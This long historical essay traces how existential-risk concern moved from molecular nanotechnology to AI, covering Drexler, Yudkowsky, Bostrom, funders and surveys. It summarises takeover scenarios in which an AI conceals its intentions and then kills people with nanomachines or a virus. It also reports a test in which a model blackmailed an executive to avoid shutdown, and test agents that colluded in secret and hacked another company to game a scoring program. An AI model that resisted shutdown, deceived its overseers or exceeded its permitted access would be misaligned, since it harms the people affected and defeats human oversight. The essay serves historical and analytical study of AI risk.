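The 2013 revenue makes Foresight look larger than it was, because donations rose sharply for one year and the institute spent only about a quarter of the money before the year ended. The oldest organisation in the field could barely pay anyone by then. Its officers received $10,000 in total that year, and it paid no other salaries. The extracted figures begin in 2010, so they don't show how far Foresight had fallen from an earlier peak.

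Foresight Institute's revenue in 2024 was about 54 times as high as in 2015, but this growth did not reflect a revival of concern about nanotechnology. Foresight now runs research hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. Its call for grant proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, closes on 31 October 2026 and offers funding for projects that either help powerful AI arrive safely or use AI to solve important scientific problems. The first of the call's three parts funds computing hardware that individuals and communities control themselves, and the second funds ways to coordinate people and AI systems and hold developers to account.

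Foresight Institute's *III. AI-first science* covers nanotechnology alongside brain emulation and longevity. The staff recall that *Engines of Creation* paired nanotechnology, the "engine of creation", with AI, the "engine of design". They write that AI has arrived while nanotechnology has lagged behind, although they think progress is now accelerating. They want AI tools that can design and simulate molecular machines, and invite work on defences and safety frameworks for advanced nanotechnology. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000.

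Foresight began with nanotechnology and never dropped it, and it still awards an annual prize in the field. But it now judges nanotechnology projects that apply for these grants partly by how far they reduce existential risk from AI, and by whether they can make real progress in the short time that may remain before human-level AI. A twenty-year plan for diamond machinery would have trouble meeting the second criterion.

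### Drexler's own move

Drexler changed subjects gradually. In January 2015 he was an academic visitor at Oxford and still answering detailed questions about nanofactories. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015) reports that he did not expect anyone to develop them in the next ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might. One of his two interviewers was Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Notes by Open Philanthropy (2016) list Drexler as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute by September 2016, when he was still discussing atomically precise manufacturing with its staff.

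Drexler's main work on AI was a long technical report for the Oxford institute, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He disagreed with the many writers on AI risk who had pictured a single agent rewriting its own code until it surpassed humans. Developers build AI systems with many separate tools to prepare data and to train and test models. Drexler expected them to automate these tasks one at a time, so that AI research could speed up enormously without any one program improving itself. The result could be a large collection of services, each with a limited task, that together do everything people had expected of a superintelligence. One service might propose engineering designs while another looks for faults in them, and neither would need long-term goals of its own.

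In *Nanosystems*, Drexler replaced his earlier assembler, a free-standing machine that copies itself, with a factory of specialised parts, none of which can copy itself alone. In 2019 he proposed a similar redesign for self-improving AI. Both redesigns make one kind of accident less likely, but someone may still build the dangerous version because it is useful to them or because they want to do harm.

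The old danger could also arise in his picture of AI. If governments have AI services that design whatever they ask for, a government could ask for a nanofactory. People would then decide what to do with it, and they would have much less time to prepare for the arms race that Gubrud described in 1997.

### How AI absorbed the nanotechnology risk

Most people who moved to AI risk were instead imagining a superintelligence that acts on its own goals. If molecular nanotechnology is possible at all, such a system could probably develop it much faster than human engineers could. If superintelligence came first, it would soon have nanotechnology too, and the outcome would depend on its goals. It could stop people from misusing nanofactories if it were benevolent, or use them to kill everyone if it were hostile. In either case, years of work on nanotechnology safety would have made little difference,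 while the same years spent on AI safety might have decided the outcome.

By 2002, Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both made the part of this argument that concerns benevolent AI. They wanted superintelligence early, partly as protection against nanotechnology. Yudkowsky worked out the part about hostile AI in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contained Phoenix and Treder's chapter. He imagined an AI that learns to predict how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories. The laboratories make the molecules and post them to a person whom the AI has paid or tricked into mixing them in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude molecular machine that takes instructions from outside, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds better machines. These are essentially the stages Drexler described in 1986, from designed proteins to machines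 of tougher material, but they take days or weeks instead of the decades he had allowed.

Bostrom used this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one example of how an AI could take over. His AI hides its intentions and prepares in secret while it is weak, then strikes once people can no longer stop it. If the weapon copies itself, the AI needs only a microscopic initial supply, which it could spread around the world at undetectable concentrations and then activate all at once. Freitas had calculated that replicators spreading on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker could avoid that delay by spreading the replicators before letting them multiply.

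Molecular machines, once feared in their own right, were therefore now feared mainly as a tool an AI might use. Yudkowsky still used them in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 online essay, where tiny diamond-like machines spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. He offered this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it might well think of something better. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, relies on nanotechnology even less. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a person playing a strong chess program, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the program will make. In their illustrative story, the AI does a great deal of damage with an engineered virus.

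The argument works only if superintelligence arrives first, because it can't deal with a danger that appears before it exists. In 1999 Yudkowsky already believed that a superintelligence could do almost anything, yet he worried more about nanotechnology because he expected it to arrive sooner. By 2014, the dates he had once predicted for nanotechnology had passed without its arrival, so his later confidence in the argument owed a lot to slow progress in the laboratories.

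It also assumes that the superintelligence is in charge. If several rival states instead had powerful AI systems that obeyed them, as in Drexler's picture, AI would make the nanotechnology risk arrive sooner, but that risk would remain separate from the risk of AI itself.

### Would experiments slow a superintelligence down?

A common objection is that no amount of intelligence can replace laboratory work. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made it in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, his term for the belief that thinking alone can solve hard problems. He argued that even a superhuman mind would have to run real-world experiments, and that many of these can't be sped up because they depend on slow processes such as the aging of cells and bodies.

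The history of mechanosynthesis somewhat supports this objection. Moriarty's diamond project got stuck on preparing and imaging a surface, and better theory alone probably would not have produced a clean piece of diamond. A superintelligence might have recommended a different material or method, but somebody would still have had to try it.

How much this matters depends mostly on how many experiments have to follow one another. If building a first working assembler takes 1,000 experiments, each lasting a day and depending on the one before, the series will last almost three years even if the thinking in between takes no time. The usual reply is that a superintelligence would need far fewer, because it could learn more from each result, rule out unpromising options by simulation and run separate lines of work in many laboratories at once. If that cut the series to 50 steps, it would last about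 seven weeks. Later stages might go faster still, because Drexler's machines were supposed to perform a million operations per second. An AI that had a few of them could test many reactions in the time a person needs to prepare one sample.

Nobody knows which number is closer for the early stages. The best evidence so far is protein folding, which both sides can use. Critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without impossibly large computers. In 2022 Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaFold 2, an AI system far below human intelligence in most respects, had largely done it. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured over about half a century. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable collection of results, because researchers have carried out only a handful of such reactions. An AI is therefore much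 more likely to speed up the route through proteins than the one that begins with diamond and a microscope tip.

A second reply is that AI would still be dangerous even if nanotechnology might take years. A hostile superintelligence that can't yet build molecular machines could use a virus, or could gain power by ordinary means and do the laboratory work later. This is roughly why Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology. It is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks AI is safe because assemblers are hard to build. However, this version lacks the sudden, undetectable strike that made the earlier scenarios so alarming, and people would have more chances to notice what an AI was doing if it needed laboratories, suppliers and several years.

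How quickly a superintelligence could develop nanofactories hardly matters to the choice between the two worries. Even if it needed twenty years, a superintelligence in control would still decide what to do with them.

### A funder looks for something to do

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker from outside the field, examined the subject in 2015. It called its review a "shallow investigation", a brief look to decide whether an area deserves more research. Its staff had noticed Phoenix and Treder's 2008 chapter and thought governments and charities were paying the risk little attention. They interviewed five people: Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who advised Open Philanthropy on science.

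The interviewees generally found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about which forms were possible and how soon they could be developed. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on feasibility and no focused effort to develop the technology.

The interviewees thought a sudden increase in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who was watching closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. Phoenix thought a government could do so in as little as ten years without any warning, by hiring less prominent physicists and chemists rather than leading ones, since observers might notice if many leading scientists stopped publishing. Still, if warning signs are likely, a funder loses little by waiting for them.

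Open Philanthropy considered what it could pay for in the meantime, and each option had a drawback:

- It could organise meetings and studies to settle whether the technology is feasible, but similar efforts had run into difficulties before.
- It could support research on policy, such as arms control. This might have little effect while experts disagreed about whether there would ever be anything to control.
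- It could fund the science itself, but that might also bring the danger closer.
- It could simply monitor progress, which would cost very little.

Drexler told the staff that he knew of no technical research agenda for reducing nanotechnology's risks, whereas MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, another organisation concerned with existential risk, had both proposed agendas for AI. He thought nanotechnology posed no danger of large accidental effects, which left deliberate misuse. He had proposed limits on what a nanofactory can make, but nobody could usefully test them until one existed.

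Policy work required agreement on whether the technology was feasible. Reaching that agreement required experiments, and successful experiments would make the technology more dangerous. A cautious donor who read the review in 2015 could reasonably have decided to do nothing, even while believing that nanofactories might one day kill a billion people. AI researchers face a similar conflict, but they have real systems to study.

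The review is limited as evidence, since five interviews can't establish what scientists in general believe. Its author, Nick Beckstead, had worked with Drexler in Oxford, and the review concentrates on Drexler's views because so few others had worked on the subject. But those connections should have made Open Philanthropy more sympathetic to the cause than most funders, and it still didn't make nanotechnology one of its main areas.

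### About one person in the field

Seven years later, 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that help solve global problems, published a profile of atomically precise manufacturing. It rated work on the subject as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, partly because its staff thought the issue was less urgent when so little was being invested in the technology. They also expected warning signs, doubted that anyone could yet do much of lasting value, and worried that careless publicity might speed up a harmful technology. They cited an estimate that the equivalent of about one full-time person was working on nanotechnology strategy, and thought the field should have at least two or three.

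That estimate came from Ben Snodin, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities who had spent much of the previous two years on the subject. He guessed there was a 20–70% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible. If it is, his median date for its arrival was 2110. He put the chance that it would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI at 1–2%. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

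He also estimated the chance that AI would come first and then produce nanotechnology by 2040. He multiplied a 16% chance of transformative AI by that date, a 50% chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it in the time left:

0.16 × 0.5 × 0.4 ≈ 3%

Adding the two cases gave Snodin 4–5%, the figure 80,000 Hours published. He called these numbers unstable, but they illustrate the absorption argument well. Even with only a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, about two-thirds of the total came from worlds in which AI arrives first. Someone who put that chance at 50% would get 10% for the second case from the same formula, and would have to lower the first because nanotechnology would have less time to arrive without AI. Snodin thought work on nanotechnology strategy would probably be much less useful in worlds where AI came first, since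 it is hard to plan for anything after such a change.

He still wanted more people to work on it, because a 1–2% chance is not negligible for something so dangerous. He thought there was about a 70% chance that advanced nanotechnology would have dramatic effects, good or bad, if it did arrive within 20 years and before transformative AI.

Other published estimates of the danger had stayed high too. The Oxford survey that gave a 5% median estimate for extinction by nanotechnology weapons took place in July 2008, a few months before the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's column ended. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord briefly discussed nanotechnology among the "other" human-caused risks. He put their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 50, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10 for AI. He did not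 specify how much of the 1 in 50 came from nanotechnology, but even a tenth of it would be twice his figure for nuclear war, which many people work to prevent.

Most people who still gave numerical estimates thought nanofactories would be very dangerous if they were developed. They mainly doubted that the technology would arrive soon or before AI.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Lack of progress is the explanation that best fits the first part of the decline. Phoenix and Treder had called the situation urgent in 2003, and five years later they had no experiment that made it look more urgent. In 2004 Drexler had also dismissed grey goo, the version of the danger that most interested the public. Treder never said he had lost confidence in the forecasts, so this explanation is an inference from the timing. Later writers were more explicit. 80,000 Hours mentioned low investment as a reason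 for less urgency, and Snodin treated 35 years of very slow progress as evidence against the technology arriving early.

The absorption argument came too late to explain the initial move away from nanotechnology on its own. Yudkowsky published the hostile version in 2008, and Bostrom's book brought it to a wide audience only in 2014. Its main premise, that superintelligence could master any technology, was already common in these circles around 2000, when they feared nanotechnology most. But the argument helps explain why so few people came back. Someone who accepts it has little reason to keep even a small team on nanotechnology, because that team would matter only if nanotechnology arrived before superintelligent AI. That came to seem less likely every year that nobody built an assembler.

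The shortage of useful work mattered most from about 2015. By then, some donors who took existential risk seriously had money to spend, and one of them looked at nanotechnology and found little work to fund. This explains why the new donors put their money elsewhere, but not why the centre went quiet in 2008, before those donors existed. It also partly overlaps with the first explanation, since working prototypes would have given safety researchers something to test.

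The pull of AI is easiest to see in individual careers. Bostrom was writing about superintelligence by 2011. Drexler joined the Oxford institute and published his AI report in 2019, after almost forty years of work on nanotechnology. Foresight's revenue passed $1 million in 2021 and has grown quickly since, and the institute now describes nearly all of its grants in terms of AI. Some of this may be fashion, or a sensible response to where the money was. But Treder left for a job that had little to do with AI, and Foresight was already down to one small salary in 2013. Very few people were left in nanotechnology by the time much money was available for AI work.

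## Why did concern about AI grow?

Concern about AI grew in two stages, which may need different explanations. Between about 2001 and 2010, a small group around the Singularity Institute came to see AI as the main danger, although the AI systems of the time could do very little. After 2012 neural networks began to work well, and over the next decade many computer scientists, executives and politicians with no connection to the Extropians became worried too.

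### AI as a cure for nanotechnology

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length document on how to make a superhuman AI benevolent. In it, Yudkowsky described AI as an existential risk and cited Bostrom's ranking. He warned that people who run from one existential risk may run into a bigger one, and he did not conclude that they should slow down. In his example, one plan has an alleged 5% chance of avoiding all risk and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk of extinction. It can feel better than a plan with a certain 20% risk, but it is more than four times as likely to end in disaster (0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%).

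He still wanted AI to come before nanotechnology, for much the same reasons as Bostrom, and added that a Friendly AI working in nanotechnology could refuse to design weapons. Drexler, then chairman of the Foresight Institute, praised the document for starting to fill "one of the greatest remaining blank spots in the picture of humanity's future".

The plan depended on making the AI friendly, which Yudkowsky thought was a fairly small job compared with building an AI. He expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as much programming effort on friendliness as on everything else. He argued that people abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that an AI would have no such history. He therefore saw no good reason to slow a Friendly AI's progress to superintelligence.

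Yudkowsky did suggest some precautions, such as a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would count the improvements it had made to itself since its programmers last checked on it. After 50,000 it would start to regard further growth as slightly undesirable and call the programmers, and after 51,000 it would put itself into stasis until they arrived. Yudkowsky knew that this works only if the AI still wants to cooperate. One of his principles was "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost".

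The document also gave a better reason to worry. Faster computers would make it easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace some of the insight needed, but not easier to work out how to make one benevolent. Eventually any good hacker might be able to build an AI. Yudkowsky concluded that people should create Friendly AI soon after AI first became feasible. His premise could equally have supported slowing the growth of computing power, but he rejected that because he thought other technologies were more dangerous.

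The institute also drew up guidelines on Friendly AI, much as Foresight had done for nanotechnology the year before. One of Foresight's rules was to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it. Yudkowsky noted that an inspector could check this fairly easily, but saw no good way to enforce a theory of friendliness.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, one of a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky says that from 1996 to 2000 he wanted any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible. He had assumed that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence would discover it and act on it. Friendly AI began as a backup plan in case life had no meaning. Having that backup let him admit a 10% chance, and then a 20% chance, that he had been wrong, without changing his plans. He still intended to start programming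 as soon as the institute had enough money.

Yudkowsky's old posts complicate this story. By January 2000 he had said he would accept even odds that AI would cause human extinction. Another essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), suggests how the story and the posts could both be true. In it he recalls admitting that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity while still believing that the Singularity would go well if people lived to see it. Even after he took up Friendly AI, he writes, he didn't emotionally believe that it could fail. Such memories are weak evidence of what someone believed years earlier, and in *My Naturalistic Awakening* he says he is unsure of the order of events or even the year.

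The change began in about 2002 with a science-fiction story he was writing, in which a physical effect forced a particular outcome to happen with no mind behind it. He had thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Comparing them with this third example led him to see all three as "optimization processes", which push the future into a narrow range of possibilities. In an intelligent machine, one part predicts what each action will lead to and another ranks the outcomes. An engineer could keep the first part and replace the second with almost any ranking, and the machine would steer towards whichever outcome the new ranking put first.

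He then reconsidered the AI he had designed in 1997. He thought that, as far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have killed everyone and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stored for no purpose.

This was a much bigger change than raising his estimate of the risk. Once he thought a hastily designed AI would almost certainly kill everyone, rushing to build AI offered no protection from nanotechnology, however dangerous it was. He decided the honest thing to say was "I'm not ready to write code", although he thought he would lose status among people trying to build general AI.

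Some readers of the 2008 essays were unconvinced. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented that solving friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a cautious group would lose the race. He also thought that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky's position produced nothing testable, which was a fair criticism at the time because nobody had a general AI to try his ideas on.

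### Why most goals could be dangerous

Yudkowsky made the argument most fully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The first of the argument's two main parts is that an AI can be intelligent without being benevolent. It could understand that people want to live and still give this no weight, just as a person can understand the rules of a religion without believing in it. Bostrom later named this claim the orthogonality thesis.

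The second part is that most goals give an AI a reason to do things that would kill people. An AI with the goal of proving a theorem, making paper clips or winning at chess can do better with more computers and energy, and it can't do any of these if someone switches it off. It could kill people without hating them because, in Yudkowsky's words, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". If the AI is powerful enough to get its way, people survive only if its goals specifically include their survival.

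Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that an AI would do something because it could. LessWrong Wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, named after an example in the chapter, gives two cases of this mistake. One person argues that nobody should build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and another argues that somebody should because it could cure diseases. Neither explains why the AI would choose to do these things. The entry also says that nobody can generalize about what AIs will want, because the range of possible AIs is too large.

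The claim that most goals are dangerous can be read as a claim about useful steps rather than final aims, since an AI could seek more energy without valuing it for its own sake. But "most goals" is still a weak point, because engineers don't pick goals at random. They train a system on particular data and reward particular behaviour, so the danger depends on whether their methods reliably find the small set of safe goals. An AI might also have limited aims that it can satisfy without taking over anything. The argument gives good reason to think that safety won't come automatically, but it doesn't show how hard safety is to achieve.

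Around 2000, the Singularity Institute intended to cause an intelligence explosion. By about 2010, its aim had changed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes that aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute still worked largely alone. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, said he had moved its focus to technical research at the start of that year partly because he thought nobody else would do it.

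This first stage came from an argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind, not from improvements in AI or large donations. The institute had very little money at the time, and a plan to start building AI would probably have been easier to fund.

### From AlexNet to the extinction statement

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per picture. AlexNet missed the right answer about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the next best entry. Using two graphics cards made for video games, the network had learned to recognise objects from about 1.2 million labelled pictures rather than from rules written by programmers.

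AlexNet showed that a fairly general method improved with more data and computing power, although it wasn't direct evidence of danger because it couldn't plan or pursue goals. Companies soon began recruiting people who understood the method. Google hired the three Toronto researchers who built AlexNet in 2013 and bought DeepMind in 2014.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. He had begun it before AlexNet, and little in the book depends on deep learning, but its readers had just seen AI start to work. The entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended it that August, and later that year he called AI "our biggest existential threat".

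Funding followed within months. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by many leading AI researchers, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Musk gave the institute $10 million that month. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. That December, Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI with $1 billion in pledges, partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled advanced AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

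Most AI researchers were still relaxed about the subject. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* recalls asking Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, about Friendly AI at a conference in 2014. Bengio jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said that researchers were very far from having to worry about such things. This is one person's memory, but it fits the public record, in which Bengio did not make extinction from AI one of his main subjects until 2023.

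OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 the following March. That month the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and Bengio signed the call. In May Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

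Governments responded quickly. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who criticize this influence, report that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a speech that September. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft would have required safety tests for the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed it.

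Surveys suggest that AI researchers mostly changed their minds about how soon advanced AI would arrive. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. In a similar survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the date was 2047. The median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% in both surveys, the first of which took place well before ChatGPT. Most of the people invited did not reply, and such estimates are largely guesses.

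### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence that an AI might work against people was theoretical. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. In one, an AI handling a company's email learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs.

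Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was one of very few ways for the AI to avoid replacement, and the company knew of no such case in ordinary use. In another version of the test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was a test. This makes it less likely that the model was just completing the story it had been given, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate.

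On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability began attacking the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says it learned on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

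METR thought the agents' main goal was to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This is close to what Yudkowsky's argument predicts, because the agents had a narrow goal and broke into another company as a step towards it. The incident also shows that many copies of an AI can cooperate without their developer noticing. But OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task, so the break-in is less surprising than it would be if they had been booking flights. Trying to do well on a test is also far from trying to take over the world. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems for several days, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would try to kill people.

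Companies have since acted as if they take the danger seriously. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. The same month, an agent got past internet restrictions during a training run at OpenAI, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company had paused training of its most capable models. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved a model planned for release in October because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. Governments are less united. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Donald Trump had promised never to "stifle" AI.

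### The case that donors and ideology drove it

Some critics think concern about AI grew because rich people paid for it. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace both the fear of superintelligence and the race to build it to a group of related movements. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that talk of a distant utopia or apocalypse draws attention away from people AI already harms. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker argues that the science behind stories about superintelligence and space colonies is poor, and that technology billionaires like these stories because they make the billionaires' own work seem like the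 most important thing in history.

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) suggests that leading AI companies warn of extinction partly so that governments will license only companies with strong internal controls, namely themselves. He also points out that existential-risk scholars are mostly white men at wealthy Western institutions, and that they rely on multiplying enormous future benefits by tiny probabilities.

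The EA Forum post about grey goo parodies that kind of calculation. If the future could hold 10⁵² lives, a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives today. At $3,000 per life, donors should be willing to spend $3 quadrillion on building Friendly AI before the nanobots arrive, and the author offers to do it for $1 million a year. The parody works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities, but it has little force against Hinton or Bengio, who think the chance of disaster is large enough to worry someone who cares only about people alive now.

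Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 and read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found vague definitions, unsupported claims that machines will become conscious, and calculations that look more precise than they are. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that an AI could keep improving itself at an accelerating rate, because ideas get harder to find and hardware runs into physical limits.

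These are real faults in that literature, but the sample leaves out a lot. Researchers publish much of the technical work on AI safety as preprints or company reports, and the paper notes that most of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals. The search also predates the evidence from 2025 and 2026. Thorstad's objection applies mainly to a sudden intelligence explosion, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without one.

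Grba also objects that software built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. But the argument is that power is useful for almost any purpose, so software could seek it as a means. His point about licensing is harder to dismiss, because a company can believe its warnings and still profit from them. But a company that only wanted publicity or protection from rivals would have little reason to pause its own training and hold back a finished product. OpenAI might have had other motives, such as fear of lawsuits after the attack.

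Shared ideology does not easily explain who disagrees with whom. In January 2026, four prominent members of the old Extropians list debated AI online. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Max More, had belonged to the same movement for years but reached opposite conclusions. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky said that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will kill everybody. More replied that not building it may be the greater risk, because everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might prevent that.

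Rich donors disagree with one another too. The investor Marc Andreessen has attacked the idea that AI could kill everyone, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Both facts count against Bareis and colleagues' claim that Andreessen and fellow investor Peter Thiel, through their ties to Vance, helped bring AI's existential risk to the centre of American policy. If money decided how much concern AI attracted, people who expect to profit from faster AI could easily outspend those who worry about it.

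### Did money or capability move first?

If donors created the concern, large donations should have come before impressive AI systems. If the systems created it, they should have come first.

For the second stage, the dates mostly support growing capability as the explanation. AlexNet came from a university laboratory with no ties to the Extropians or the Singularity Institute, more than two years before Musk's $10 million donation. The next few years are a better test. By 2017 donors were spending tens of millions of dollars on AI safety, but most politicians and many senior researchers ignored the subject for another five years, then took it up within months of ChatGPT's release. Donations had funded the organisations that wrote the 2023 letters, so they affected what people signed and how quickly, but they don't explain why Hinton, who had spent his career building neural networks, changed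 his mind that spring.

The order is less clear if the test includes investment in AI itself. Thiel was an important early donor to the Singularity Institute, and in 2010 its annual conference helped DeepMind's founders to meet him. He became one of their first investors, two years before AlexNet. OpenAI also began partly as a response to fear of AI, then built the systems that spread that fear much more widely. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that people who believed in superintelligence helped to pay for the race towards it, some of them because they feared it. But their money could produce capable systems only because the method worked.

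Many of the same people had believed just as strongly in nanotechnology, which had a rich backer of its own in James Von Ehr, the founder of Zyvex. But in 2015 Open Philanthropy passed over nanotechnology and helped pay for the first large round of AI safety grants, and AI became one of its main causes. Shared beliefs and wealthy supporters can't explain this difference, because both subjects had them. By then AI researchers had working systems to study, while nobody had built a molecular assembler.

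## Could the difference have been foreseen around 2000?

Between 1998 and 2008, a careful observer could have found several reasons to expect steadier progress in AI than in nanotechnology, many of them in papers that members of the Extropians list wrote or read. But the same papers suggested that human-level AI was probably decades away. Many AI researchers thought it was much further off, and many insiders expected nanotechnology to arrive first.

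### Computing power

AI depended on computers, and anyone could measure how fast computers were improving. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, but that it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers were as powerful as a brain. Until then, he expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press.

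In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the speed a computer would need. He started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

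Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov might plausibly be able to apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no independent way to measure that fraction.

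Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the brain's computing power from its neurons instead. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 connections that carry about 100 signals per second. At five bits per signal, this comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher, and he used Moravec's figure as the lower bound. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten more years to use machines that powerful.

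The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, but this matters less than it seems to because computing power was growing so fast. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Sandberg thought that matching the brain might take 100 times as much computing power as Moravec had estimated. At one doubling a year, that would delay the date by less than seven years.

Part of the forecast had come true by October 2005, when Bostrom added a note that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, within the period he had predicted. Nobody could make a comparable forecast for nanotechnology, because no measured trend led to an assembler. Engineers do not learn how to put single molecules in place by etching finer patterns on chips, although the shrinking of chip features towards the size of molecules may have looked like such a trend.

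Computing power therefore favoured AI, and people said so at the time. Members of the Extropians list also knew the argument, because Bostrom had told them about Moravec's paper in a March post, *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998).

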